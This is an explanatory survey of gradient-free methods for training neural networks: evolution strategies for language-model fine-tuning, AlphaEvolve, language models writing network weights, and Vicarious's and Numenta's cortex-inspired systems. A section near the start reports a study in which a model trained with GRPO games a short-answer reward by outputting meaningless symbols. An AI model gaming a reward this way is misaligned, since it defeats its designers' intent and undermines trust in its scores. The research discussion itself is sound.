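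Accuracy on a single attempt may miss an advantage of evolution strategies. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO using equal computation, and counted how often at least one of several answers was right. GRPO improved single attempts more on average. With 16 or 32 attempts, evolution strategies did better, and in one group of tests GRPO fell below the untrained model in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO appears to concentrate on answers the model was already likely to give and to make rarer correct answers harder to reach.

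### The claim of less reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. They trained a model with seven billion weights by rewarding short answers, without directly rewarding correct ones. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. When trained with evolution strategies, it earned similar rewards and never did this in the reported runs.

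Their explanation is that evolution strategies optimise the average score of many nearby models. A trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights stops working when noise is added, so it contributes little to the average. This makes sense for fragile tricks, but averaging gives no protection against a trick that nearby models can also perform. Evolutionary searches have often exploited flawed scores, as a later section describes.

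The evidence comes from one task and one model. GRPO also stopped producing nonsense when the researchers strengthened a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities. It then scored 0.911, close to the best evolution result of 0.919, although the penalty has to be tuned and evolution strategies didn't need one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, but the test of short answers doesn't establish this much broader claim.

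### Making large populations cheap

Evolution strategies save memory because they don't store the intermediate values that backpropagation needs, but they have to run many slightly different networks. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* describes this as requiring substantial GPU-hours (hours of work by one of the processors used to train networks).

 The same 2026 paper tries to reduce the cost by dividing the weights into groups and searching them separately.

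EGGROLL, a method from Sarkar and colleagues, uses simpler noise to reduce how many random numbers are needed. Ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random number for every weight in every copy. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is about 16.8 million numbers per copy. EGGROLL instead draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other to fill a 4,096-by-4,096 grid, called a rank-one matrix. It therefore stores only 8,192 numbers per copy.

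The saving in computation comes from rearranging the layer's arithmetic. If x is the input and M is the shared grid of weights, then

x(M + σABᵀ) = xM + σ(xA)Bᵀ

A GPU can calculate xM, which takes the most computation, efficiently for many copies together because they all use the same M. Each copy then needs only a correction that takes little computation. EGGROLL trained models with a billion weights about a hundred times as fast as the ordinary method at large population sizes. The combined update can have a rank above one because it adds up many different rank-one grids.

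Simpler noise could make the estimates worse, but Kaya and Hashemi calculate that it adds only 0.098% to the random error for a layer of this size. They also construct an artificial problem in which rank-one noise pushes the weights away from the best solution, but they found no such effect in their tests on language models.

LOO-ROLL, an improved version of EGGROLL, evaluates each random direction differently. EGGROLL tests every direction twice, once adding the noise and once subtracting it. LOO-ROLL tests it once and compares the score with the average score of the other copies of the model. In about 29 hours of training on a model with 14 billion weights, LOO-ROLL made 523 updates and EGGROLL made 200. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 52.8% for LOO-ROLL and 44.7% for EGGROLL.

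When both methods ran the same number of tests, LOO-ROLL halved the error in the estimated gradient but usually did not clearly improve accuracy. This fits the idea that most of the error lies in directions that don't matter. These experiments compare two evolution strategies, so they don't show whether LOO-ROLL would beat GRPO.

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO. With the same hardware and training time, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on the GPU, while GRPO could generate 64. The model was a recurrent network, which suits large populations especially well because it needs little memory for each answer. On the more common transformer models, the two methods performed about equally.

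### Does evolution make models forget?

Random drift in the weights can damage a network's other abilities even when it doesn't harm the task being trained. The score measures only that task, so nothing corrects the drift. Gradient descent doesn't move the weights in directions that don't affect the task, because the gradient is zero in those directions.

Abdi and colleagues found this kind of damage. They used evolution strategies to train a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

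Hoy and colleagues trained a larger model on four tasks in turn. Its weights moved 87 to 107 times as far with evolution strategies as with GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. But scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Performance on earlier tasks held up fairly well with 100 training steps per task but clearly declined with 300.

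Ba and colleagues argue that large movements don't have to cause forgetting. They found that the improvement on the trained task comes from a small share of the weight changes, the larger ones, and that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting to small training sets. Both earlier teams used only 200 examples per task, but GRPO trained on equally small sets without the same loss of general knowledge. Overfitting therefore can't be the whole explanation unless evolution strategies are more prone to it.

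According to the random-walk formula, stopping early reduces the drift, and using four times as many copies halves it for the same number of steps. If Ba and colleagues are right that the smaller changes contribute little, developers might also be able to discard those changes after training. Each remedy needs testing on a broad range of abilities, since a model can lose one skill while gaining another.

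For fine-tuning, evolution strategies are now a realistic alternative to GRPO, especially when memory is scarce or the score comes from a system that can't be differentiated. The two methods are about equally accurate overall, but evolution strategies carry a greater, though manageable, risk of forgetting. This approach still depends on gradient descent, because every large model in these experiments had acquired most of its capabilities through backpropagation before being fine-tuned without gradients.

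### Pretraining is a harder test

A network with random weights has no existing skills for evolution to adjust, but small networks can still learn from that starting point. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier with 60,000 weights from scratch, using 16 copies per step. Language models are much larger and have much more to learn.

The most ambitious attempt is a small language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch with EGGROLL. It predicts text one character at a time and uses only 8-bit integers, which can take 256 values. Such coarse numbers make backpropagation difficult, because a small update may leave a weight unchanged. Evolution strategies can test the model in the same integer form in which it will run.

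With 1,048,576 copies per step, the evolved model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unseen text (fewer bits mean better predictions). A transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation, needed 3.58. Both trained on the same amount of text per step, but the evolved model took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. Populations of two did much worse, so the small populations that suffice for fine-tuning don't appear to be enough here.

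The comparison also favours evolution because the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent. Developers normally train transformers with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The two networks also had different designs, so the difference in their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Evolution strategies can pretrain a small model, but the computation required would be prohibitive for a large one. Using 180 times as much computation might make sense if text were scarce and computing power plentiful. A more promising use is training networks that backpropagation handles badly, such as integer models that need little computation to run, but someone would first have to show that the method still works when those networks are thousands of times larger.

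## Language models that evolve programs and write weights

Evolution takes a lot of computation to find a billion weights, but it can also search for short programs, with a pretrained language model making the changes. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) work this way, and neither computes a gradient to decide which program to try next. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a language model write the weights of other networks directly. These methods all depend on a model trained by gradient descent, so it is hard to say how much the gradient-free part contributes.

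### How FunSearch works

One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem. It asks how many points you can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and his colleagues wrote a fixed routine that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch had to find only the short function that sets the priorities, by repeating four steps:

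1. Take two programs from a store of earlier attempts, favouring high scores and short code.
2. Show both to a language model, with the better one last, and ask for a further improved version.
3. Run the new program and score it by the size of the point set it produces.
4. Add it to the store if it works, and discard it if it crashes or breaks the rules.

The store consists of separate populations called islands. Every few hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a good program on a surviving island, which keeps the search from converging on one idea too early. The language model's weights never change. After roughly a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Most of the model's suggestions were useless, but the scorer filtered them out, so they wasted only computing time.

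### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger models from Google's Gemini family. It can edit whole files of code, and it needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 grid of 2 by 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

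In methods of this kind, each multiplication takes a weighted sum of the entries of the first matrix times a weighted sum of the entries of the second. Every entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the 48 products. If u, v and w stand for the three sets of weights, the method is correct when, for every entry a of the first matrix, b of the second and c of the answer,

u₁(a)v₁(b)w₁(c) + … + u₄₈(a)v₄₈(b)w₄₈(c) = 1 if a × b belongs in c, and 0 otherwise

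Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations in 48 × 48 = 2,304 unknowns.

Google's team gave AlphaEvolve a standard program for solving such equations, which starts with random weights and reduces the total squared error with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The language models then proposed edits, such as a different optimiser, starting values or loss. The scorer ran each version from many random starts and recorded the fewest multiplications for which it found a solution, and how often it did so. Good versions went into later prompts. The final program had accumulated 15 rounds of changes, and the numbers in its solution were close enough to simple values that rounding them gave an exact solution.

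AlphaEvolve therefore found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a program that searched for them with gradient descent. This famous result of evolutionary search relied on gradients both in the model that proposed the edits and in the program it edited.

Anyone can check the answer by working through the 4,096 equations. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that avoids complex numbers. An older method by Abraham Waksman needs only 46 multiplications, but it assumes that x × y equals y × x. That assumption fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so his method can't be used on blocks as Strassen's can. Saving one multiplication in 49 has little practical benefit.

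### Google's own gains, and what followed

AlphaEvolve's engineering results are harder to check because Google measured them on its own systems. Google says that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also says that AlphaEvolve, which searches without gradients, sped up one common operation by up to 32.5% and an important operation in Gemini's gradient-descent training by 23%, which shortened that training by 1%.

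Late in 2025 two mathematicians from outside Google DeepMind, Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, worked with two of its researchers to test AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several.

Two papers from early 2026 cast doubt on how much the evolutionary part matters. Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal found that much simpler ways of sampling from a language model did as well as elaborate code-evolution systems, or better. On the mathematical problems, how people framed the search and what knowledge they put in the prompt mattered more than the evolutionary algorithm. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* describes a method that brings gradient descent back into the search by training the language model with reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem. The paper reports better results with this method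 than AlphaEvolve achieved on some of the same problems.

AlphaEvolve's developers ran their own ablations on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Results got worse when they removed evolution and gave the model the original program every time, and also when they used only a small language model. Evolution therefore did better than starting afresh each time, but a simple method that lets the model build on its last attempt would be a stronger baseline.

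### Writing the weights directly

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT post by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues, appeared on 2 November 2026. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights from a plain-language description, without an optimiser or gradient descent. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* compares ordinary training to natural selection and this method to genetic engineering.

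The largest network that a model wrote for the MIT team plays Go on a 9 by 9 board. It has six hidden layers of 512 units and about 1.5 million weights. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises the experiment and repeats it with another model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write Python code to set the weights, but could run the network only in a limited number of practice batches of 128 games each. With no practice games, its network won more than half its games against each of two small networks trained by PPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method. With 50 batches, it also beat a PPO network of its own size that had trained on 20 million games.

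In Kundu's version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could construct the weights with code that contained Go logic, but it could not simulate games, fit the weights to data or run the network outside the practice batches. Each final network then played 128 games against each opponent.

| Practice batches allowed | Wins against small network 1 | Wins against small network 2 | Wins against equal-sized network |
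|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| 10 | 97.3% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| 25 | 97.7% | 99.2% | 90.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

These scores are better than the original's, but the opponents were much weaker. The equal-sized network had trained on only 0.71 million games, and a simple bot that captures stones when it can and otherwise plays almost at random beat it in 42% of their games. Practice didn't reliably help. The experiment can't show that the model learned from the games, because there was only one run for each budget and the model already won at least 85% of its games before any practice.

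The written networks are programs laid out as weights. They copy the positions of the stones from layer to layer and keep a running score for each possible move. One kind of unit outputs exactly 1 when a neighbouring group of enemy stones has only one empty point left beside it, so the next move can capture the group. At most 2% of the weights are nonzero.

### Programs in disguise

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) tested this interpretation at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers asked Astra for a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout, in one reply and without tools. Its three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original post. In the best-known design, only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two language models separately translated an Astra network back into Python without running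 it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

When Goworek and colleagues mirrored the game or turned it upside down, Astra wrote new networks that averaged 515. Its network for the normal game scored almost nothing on these versions, so Astra wasn't simply recalling a network. The comparison with training is less convincing. The MIT team's PPO network scored 25, but other researchers report about 680 for a well-tuned PPO on this game, possibly under different conditions.

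Kundu tested Claude on simple control problems, including one for which it didn't know a good program. For a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, Claude wrote the textbook rule of always pushing in the direction of motion into the network. It had no equally good rule for swinging up a two-part pendulum, and the best network it wrote in a single reply took about 173 steps on average to do it, compared with 91 for a briefly trained PPO network. Feedback did help on this problem, since after five practice batches of 32 attempts each, Claude wrote a network that took about 85 steps.

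*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tested language models on unpublished games. Given a game's source code, the models wrote networks that handled new levels better than the same networks did when trained on a few example levels, because the code contained rules that the examples didn't reveal. But one of these networks lost most of its success after a single PPO update, so developers can't simply have a model write a rough network and then improve it by ordinary training.

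### Handwritten digits

Recognising handwriting is a better test of learning, because nobody can write down a short, exact rule for what makes a 7. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit classifier in one reply, without showing it any images. Its three networks averaged 49.6% on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Guessing would score about 10%, so Astra could turn some general knowledge of digit shapes into weights. But simply comparing each image with the average picture of each digit scores 82.0%, and training the same network by gradient descent scores 96.7%.

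Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 feedback on each of its 50 attempts to write code that sets all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network. The feedback was the network's loss and accuracy on 10,000 training images, and a table of which digits the network had confused. Claude never saw the test images, and the rules banned fitting, regression and automated search. Three runs scored 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on the test set, about what Adam reaches after 50 gradient steps.

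The best run started at 71% with line detectors and hand-drawn digit templates, and later added corner detectors. Claude spent 22 of its 50 steps measuring the data, then rebuilt the classifier from those measurements at step 31, which raised accuracy to 89%. This is close to fitting a statistical model by hand, since Claude was learning from the training images a few numbers at a time. The gain of 20 points over its first attempt is the clearest evidence here of learning without gradients in the outer loop. But the network was very small, the task is one of the easiest in machine learning, and each step required a large language model to reason about what to change.

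### Editing a language model

The MIT team claimed that Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space, and the edit largely stopped this. Kundu's replication with Claude used a different method. It made the model's choice of words more random and adjusted how readily the model wrote "Wait" or finished its reasoning, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1%. The extra randomness alone brought the score to about 21%. No edit helped a second model, which rarely got stuck repeating itself. The edits therefore seem to have let the first model use an ability it had already gained in training.

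*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that a model may find an edit that improves a test score by searching, without understanding the weights. Either route would count as gradient-free, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes to use the method to inspect AI systems. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests of how well models write and edit weights, found that they could write working control networks from scratch but couldn't yet make precise repairs to language models without damaging them elsewhere.

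### Who gets the credit

AlphaEvolve and weight-space programming are hybrids of gradient descent and gradient-free search. The outer search chooses each change using a score or the model's own reasoning, and weight-space programming never applies gradient updates to the finished network. But the changes are good because gradient descent trained the model that proposes them. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks the ability to edit weights probably arose because the model had trained on earlier experiments in which people edited weights.

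The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives more of the credit to the symbolic parts. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he lists AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code among the successes of neurosymbolic AI. Leaked source code showed that Claude Code contains a 3,167-line file of conventional code with 486 branch points. Marcus argues that the tool is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and calls this a "massive vindication" of what he has said for 25 years.

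Marcus is right that these systems are neurosymbolic, and in AlphaEvolve the symbolic part is essential. Without an exact scorer, the system couldn't pick out a record-breaking program from thousands of bad ones. But a count of branch points doesn't show how much Claude Code's conventional code contributes to its performance. Developers have also surrounded language models with ordinary code for years, so its presence alone can't explain a recent improvement. According to a reader's comment under Marcus's essay, GPT-3's developers used simple text matching to filter its output.

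The best test is to change only the model. Goworek and colleagues did this for Breakout, with one prompt and no tools. A network written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, scored 14, and Astra's averaged 457. Better training accounts for that jump, since no new symbolic machinery was added around the model. They suspect the training was reinforcement learning on programming tasks, but their evidence is indirect. Each company's newer models split text into tokens exactly as its older ones did, which suggests further training of the same base model. They also found that models could write a good Breakout program about one generation before they could write the same strategy as weights.

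If they are right, Marcus still has a point, because training on programming tasks usually involves running the code to see whether it works, so the model would have learned from an exact checker during training. FunSearch's developers reported that its results were not very sensitive to the choice of language model, provided the model had trained on enough code, whereas AlphaEvolve did benefit from stronger models.

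None of these experiments replaced the language model with random edits while keeping the store and the scorer, so they don't show how well the gradient-free part works alone. AlexNot, the evolutionary system without a neural network, comes closest to that test. It solved far fewer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than the best systems in which a language model proposed the solutions.

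## Vicarious and Numenta, two companies built on theories of the cortex

AlexNot's designers chose its built-in knowledge by thinking about the puzzles. Two Californian companies, Numenta and Vicarious, instead studied the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and thought, for structure to build into their systems. Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George and Donna Dubinsky founded Numenta in 2005, and George left in 2010 to start Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix. Both companies hoped that a system organised like the cortex would learn from far less data than a deep network needs.

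### The Recursive Cortical Network

Vicarious published its best-known system, the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), in the journal *Science* in 2017. The paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, describes a probability model of how images arise. Bayesian Program Learning takes a similar approach to handwriting, but it models the movements of a pen, while the RCN models the outlines of objects. Computer Vision News (2018) chose the paper for review partly because it went against the trend by not using deep learning.

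The RCN has separate models for an object's contours and its surface (its colours and textures). A black letter A and a brick-patterned A have the same contours, so a system that has learned one can recognise the other. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) calls built-in assumptions such as this separation "scaffolding" and argues that evolution gave the cortex something similar.

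The contour model is a hierarchy in which short edges make up corners and curves, which make up whole letters. Each part can be in any of several nearby positions, so the model tolerates distortion. Lateral connections between neighbouring parts stop them from moving so far apart that the outline breaks.

The RCN recognises an object by using message passing to find the arrangement of parts that best matches the image. Suppose a stroke has three segments, and neighbouring segments can be at most one position apart. The numbers below measure how well the edges in the image match each position.

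| Segment | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Choosing the best position for each segment separately gives a total of 11, but it puts the top on the left and the middle on the right, which breaks the stroke. Message passing starts at the top and computes the best compatible top score for each position of the middle segment. These scores, 4, 4, 1, are the message to the middle segment. Adding the middle segment's own scores gives 4, 6, 4. The message to the bottom segment is then 6, 6, 6, and adding that segment's scores gives 7, 6, 10. The best total for an unbroken stroke is 10, and tracing the choices back gives a stroke that slants from left to centre to right.

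Ten segments with ten possible positions each have ten billion arrangements, but message passing needs only about 900 comparisons. Real outlines contain loops, which make the answer approximate. In the RCN, messages also travel up and down the hierarchy, so strong evidence for a letter can help locate one of its edges that another letter hides.

### CAPTCHAs and the comparison with neural networks

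Vicarious tested the RCN on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites used to keep out automated visitors. The company reports that a single model solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. Humans solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science. A CAPTCHA system counts as ineffective once a machine can solve 1% of its puzzles. When the researchers tuned the model to one style, its accuracy was as high as 90%.

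The *Science* paper also reports that the RCN read text in photographs more accurately than deep networks while using one three-hundredth as much training data. According to Vicarious, convolutional networks trained on CAPTCHAs did badly when the letters were spaced slightly differently, but the RCN still did well. Vicarious made the images for this test itself.

*Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) trained neural networks on CAPTCHAs generated by a program. The networks solved CAPTCHAs quickly and accurately. They too were brittle, but they became more robust when the researchers improved the program. If a program can produce unlimited examples, needing 300 times as many is only a small disadvantage. But writing the program requires knowing how the images arise, and Vicarious had put much the same knowledge into its model.

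The RCN was less impressive on Omniglot, where it made more than twice as many errors as Bayesian Program Learning, whose built-in knowledge was better suited to handwriting.

### Schema Networks and Breakout

Vicarious also tried to learn the rules of video games. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. The system learns "schemas", rules such as "if the ball is touching a brick, a reward comes next". A schema applies only if all its conditions hold, and the system predicts an event if at least one schema for it applies.

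The system looks for rules that minimise

average prediction error + C × number of conditions

where C sets the penalty for complexity. Finding the best set of rules takes too long except in very small games, so the system adds one schema at a time. Each new schema must make no false predictions on the training data and must explain some events that the earlier ones missed. The search uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising a quantity under constraints, and does not use backpropagation.

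To play, the system uses message passing to check which rewards look reachable, picks the one it can reach soonest, and works backwards to the actions that lead to it. For example, if the ball must hit a brick to earn a reward, the paddle must first meet the ball where it will bounce towards that brick. The same rules work when the layout changes because the ball still bounces the same way.

Kansky and colleagues compared this with A3C, the gradient-based method used as a baseline for evolution strategies on Atari games. Neither system had trained on the four variations below.

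| Variation | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling three balls | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

These differences are large, especially since the A3C scores average only the best two of five training runs, but they can't be attributed to the learning method alone. The Schema Network received a list of objects and their parts, so it didn't have to learn to find them in images. A3C received similar information as extra image channels, which helped it on two variations, but it wasn't designed to use information in that form. A3C also learns which action to take without building a model of the game, whereas the Schema Network learns a model and plans with it. A neural network that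 learned to predict the game and then planned would have been a closer comparison.

The two methods also trained differently. A3C had 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, and the Schema Network had 100,000 frames of a smaller version. A3C's total was far below the 320 million frames per game in the Atari comparison, although Vicarious's version of Breakout was simpler. In another test, both methods trained for 200,000 frames on the same game, in which hitting bricks of some colours lost points. When the researchers then put all of those bricks on one side, the Schema Network scored 5.77 on average and A3C with object labels scored 1.55, with wide variation between games. Because both methods had the same training, this is fairer evidence that the Schema Network's rules transferred better.

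The largest limitation, which Kansky and colleagues acknowledge, is that nothing in their games happened by chance and the system always knew exactly where every object was. The learning algorithm fails if the same situation can lead to two outcomes.

*Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied a later version to Atari Breakout, again supplying the type of every object. The system played about as well with another ball added, without further training. But in some games it couldn't finish clearing the bricks, because after breaking through to the top wall it could no longer find a future reward to plan for.

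### The sale of Vicarious

Vicarious set out to build the first artificial general intelligence, according to its website, but became a robots-as-a-service business. In 2022 Intrinsic, an industrial robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought the business for an undisclosed price. According to Intrinsic, Phoenix and a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff moved to Intrinsic, and George took a smaller team to DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. Vicarious had raised $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). In 2026 Intrinsic became part of Google, according to Intrinsic's announcement.

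We can't tell from the sale whether the RCN was a dead end, since companies are sold for many reasons. But the RCN's published successes were on letters and simple games, where people could specify the important structure in advance, so they are weak evidence that the same approach would have worked on ordinary photographs or in a busy factory.

### Numenta's sequence memory

Numenta first became known for Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), which is both a theory of how the cortex learns sequences and a set of algorithms based on that theory. HTM uses sparse distributed representations, which are patterns of activity across a large group of cells with very few active at once, typically 40 out of 2,048.

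There are about 2.4 × 10⁸⁴ such patterns, so the system won't run out of them. Two random patterns share about 0.8 active cells on average (40 × 40 / 2,048), and the chance that they share 20 or more is less than one in 10²⁵. The system can therefore recognise a pattern even when noise has replaced half of its active cells.

HTM's sequence memory has to deal with words like "bone" and "pony", where the right prediction after "on" depends on the first letter. It arranges its cells in columns, and each letter activates a particular set of columns. Every column contains several cells, so one cell can stand for "o after b" and another for "o after p". The memory works as follows:

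1. If enough of the cells connected to a given cell have just been active, that cell becomes ready to fire. This is a prediction.
2. When the next letter arrives, the ready cells in its columns fire and suppress their neighbours. If a column has no ready cells, all of its cells fire.
3. The algorithm strengthens connections that led to correct predictions and weakens those that led to wrong ones.

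After training, "b-o-n" activates different cells from "p-o-n", so HTM predicts "e" after the first and "y" after the second. The learning rule is local, meaning that each connection changes based only on the activity of the two cells it joins. Unlike predictive coding, another theory of the brain based on prediction, HTM does not pass numerical errors between layers. It can keep learning from a stream of data without separate periods of training.

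These predictions can also be used to spot anomalies. If 30 of the 40 columns that become active contained no ready cells, the anomaly score is 30/40, or 0.75. In 2015 Numenta released the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which contains 58 data streams, such as server loads and temperature readings, and gives more credit for detecting a problem early. HTM came first in Numenta's published comparison, but only narrowly, and Numenta had designed the benchmark. The computer scientists Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that several popular anomaly benchmarks, including Numenta's, contain wrong labels and anomalies that are too easy to find.

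From about 2019, Numenta concentrated on making ordinary deep networks sparse. If only 5% of the weights are nonzero and only 10% of the units are active, about 0.5% of the multiplications involve two nonzero numbers. Hardware that could skip all the others would do 1/200 of the multiplications, although finding the nonzero numbers takes some extra work. Numenta kept HTM's sparsity but replaced its learning rule with backpropagation, probably because customers could use a faster deep network for jobs that deep learning already did well.

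### How Monty recognises an object

Numenta's research on the cortex continued in the Thousand Brains Project, which became an independent nonprofit in 2025. The project starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory adds that each column learns models of whole objects by tracking where its part of the eye or skin is relative to the object. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tests the first system built on this theory, Monty, which is named after Mountcastle.

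Monty's version of a column is a "learning module", whose sensor covers only a small patch of an object at a time. As the sensor moves, the module stores points in a reference frame, a three-dimensional coordinate system attached to the object. Each point records a location, the directions in which the surface faces and curves, and features such as colour. Storing a point takes one step and doesn't involve a gradient. During training, Leadholm and colleagues supplied each object's name and orientation, so Monty only had to store points in the right places.

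To recognise an object, Monty keeps many hypotheses, each with an object, an orientation, a location on the object and an evidence score. It calculates possible orientations directly. If a stored patch faces north and the matching patch on the real object faces east, the object may have turned by 90 degrees. After each movement, Monty updates the location in every hypothesis:

new location = old location + movement, rotated into the object's own coordinates

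It then compares what the sensor detects with the points stored near the new location. Shape matters more than colour in this comparison, because a surface facing the wrong way lowers the evidence, while the wrong colour only fails to raise it.

In the simplified example below, a match adds 1 and a mismatch subtracts 1, though Monty's real scores are graded. The sensor starts on an upright curved wall that could belong to a mug, a soup can or the upper part of a bowl.

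| Hypothesis | Start | Move 4 cm down: upright wall | Move 2 cm sideways: upright wall | Jump to the right: handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, handle on the right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mug, handle on the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Soup can | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Bowl | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The downward movement is evidence against the bowl, because a bowl's wall would have curved inwards. The sideways movement leaves three hypotheses tied. To choose a more informative movement, Monty can overlay its stored models of the mug and the can and find the point on the mug farthest from the can, which is on the handle. The sensor jumps to where the handle should be and detects it, which identifies both the object and its orientation. Choosing actions for the information they provide is also important in active inference, the approach of the company VERSES.

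Several modules can work together by voting. Suppose one module's sensor is on the rim of a mug and another's is 6 cm to the right. The rim module uses this offset to calculate where the other sensor should be on the mug, and sends that location as a vote. The other module raises its evidence only for hypotheses near that location. The modules therefore have to agree on what the object is, where it is and how it is turned. In the 2025 tests, adding modules greatly reduced the number of steps Monty needed and left accuracy about the same.

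### What the 2025 experiments found

The experiments used simulated versions of 77 household objects, presented one at a time. Monty learned each object from 14 orientations. Guessing would be right 1.3% of the time.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
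| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last result is good evidence that Monty relies mostly on shape, since it had never encountered the objects in that colour and some have very similar shapes. Choosing movements cleverly helped less than the mug example suggests. With a finger-like sensor that already followed edges and curves, doing so raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

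Leadholm and colleagues then compared Monty with vision transformers, transformer networks for images. They stopped Monty's sensor from moving around the object because each transformer saw an object from only one side. After a single view of each object, Monty named the object correctly about 50% of the time, compared with about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch with 75 passes through the data. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images was about as accurate at naming objects but worse at judging their orientation. Monty's orientation estimates were also imprecise, with a mean error of 46 degrees after eight views.

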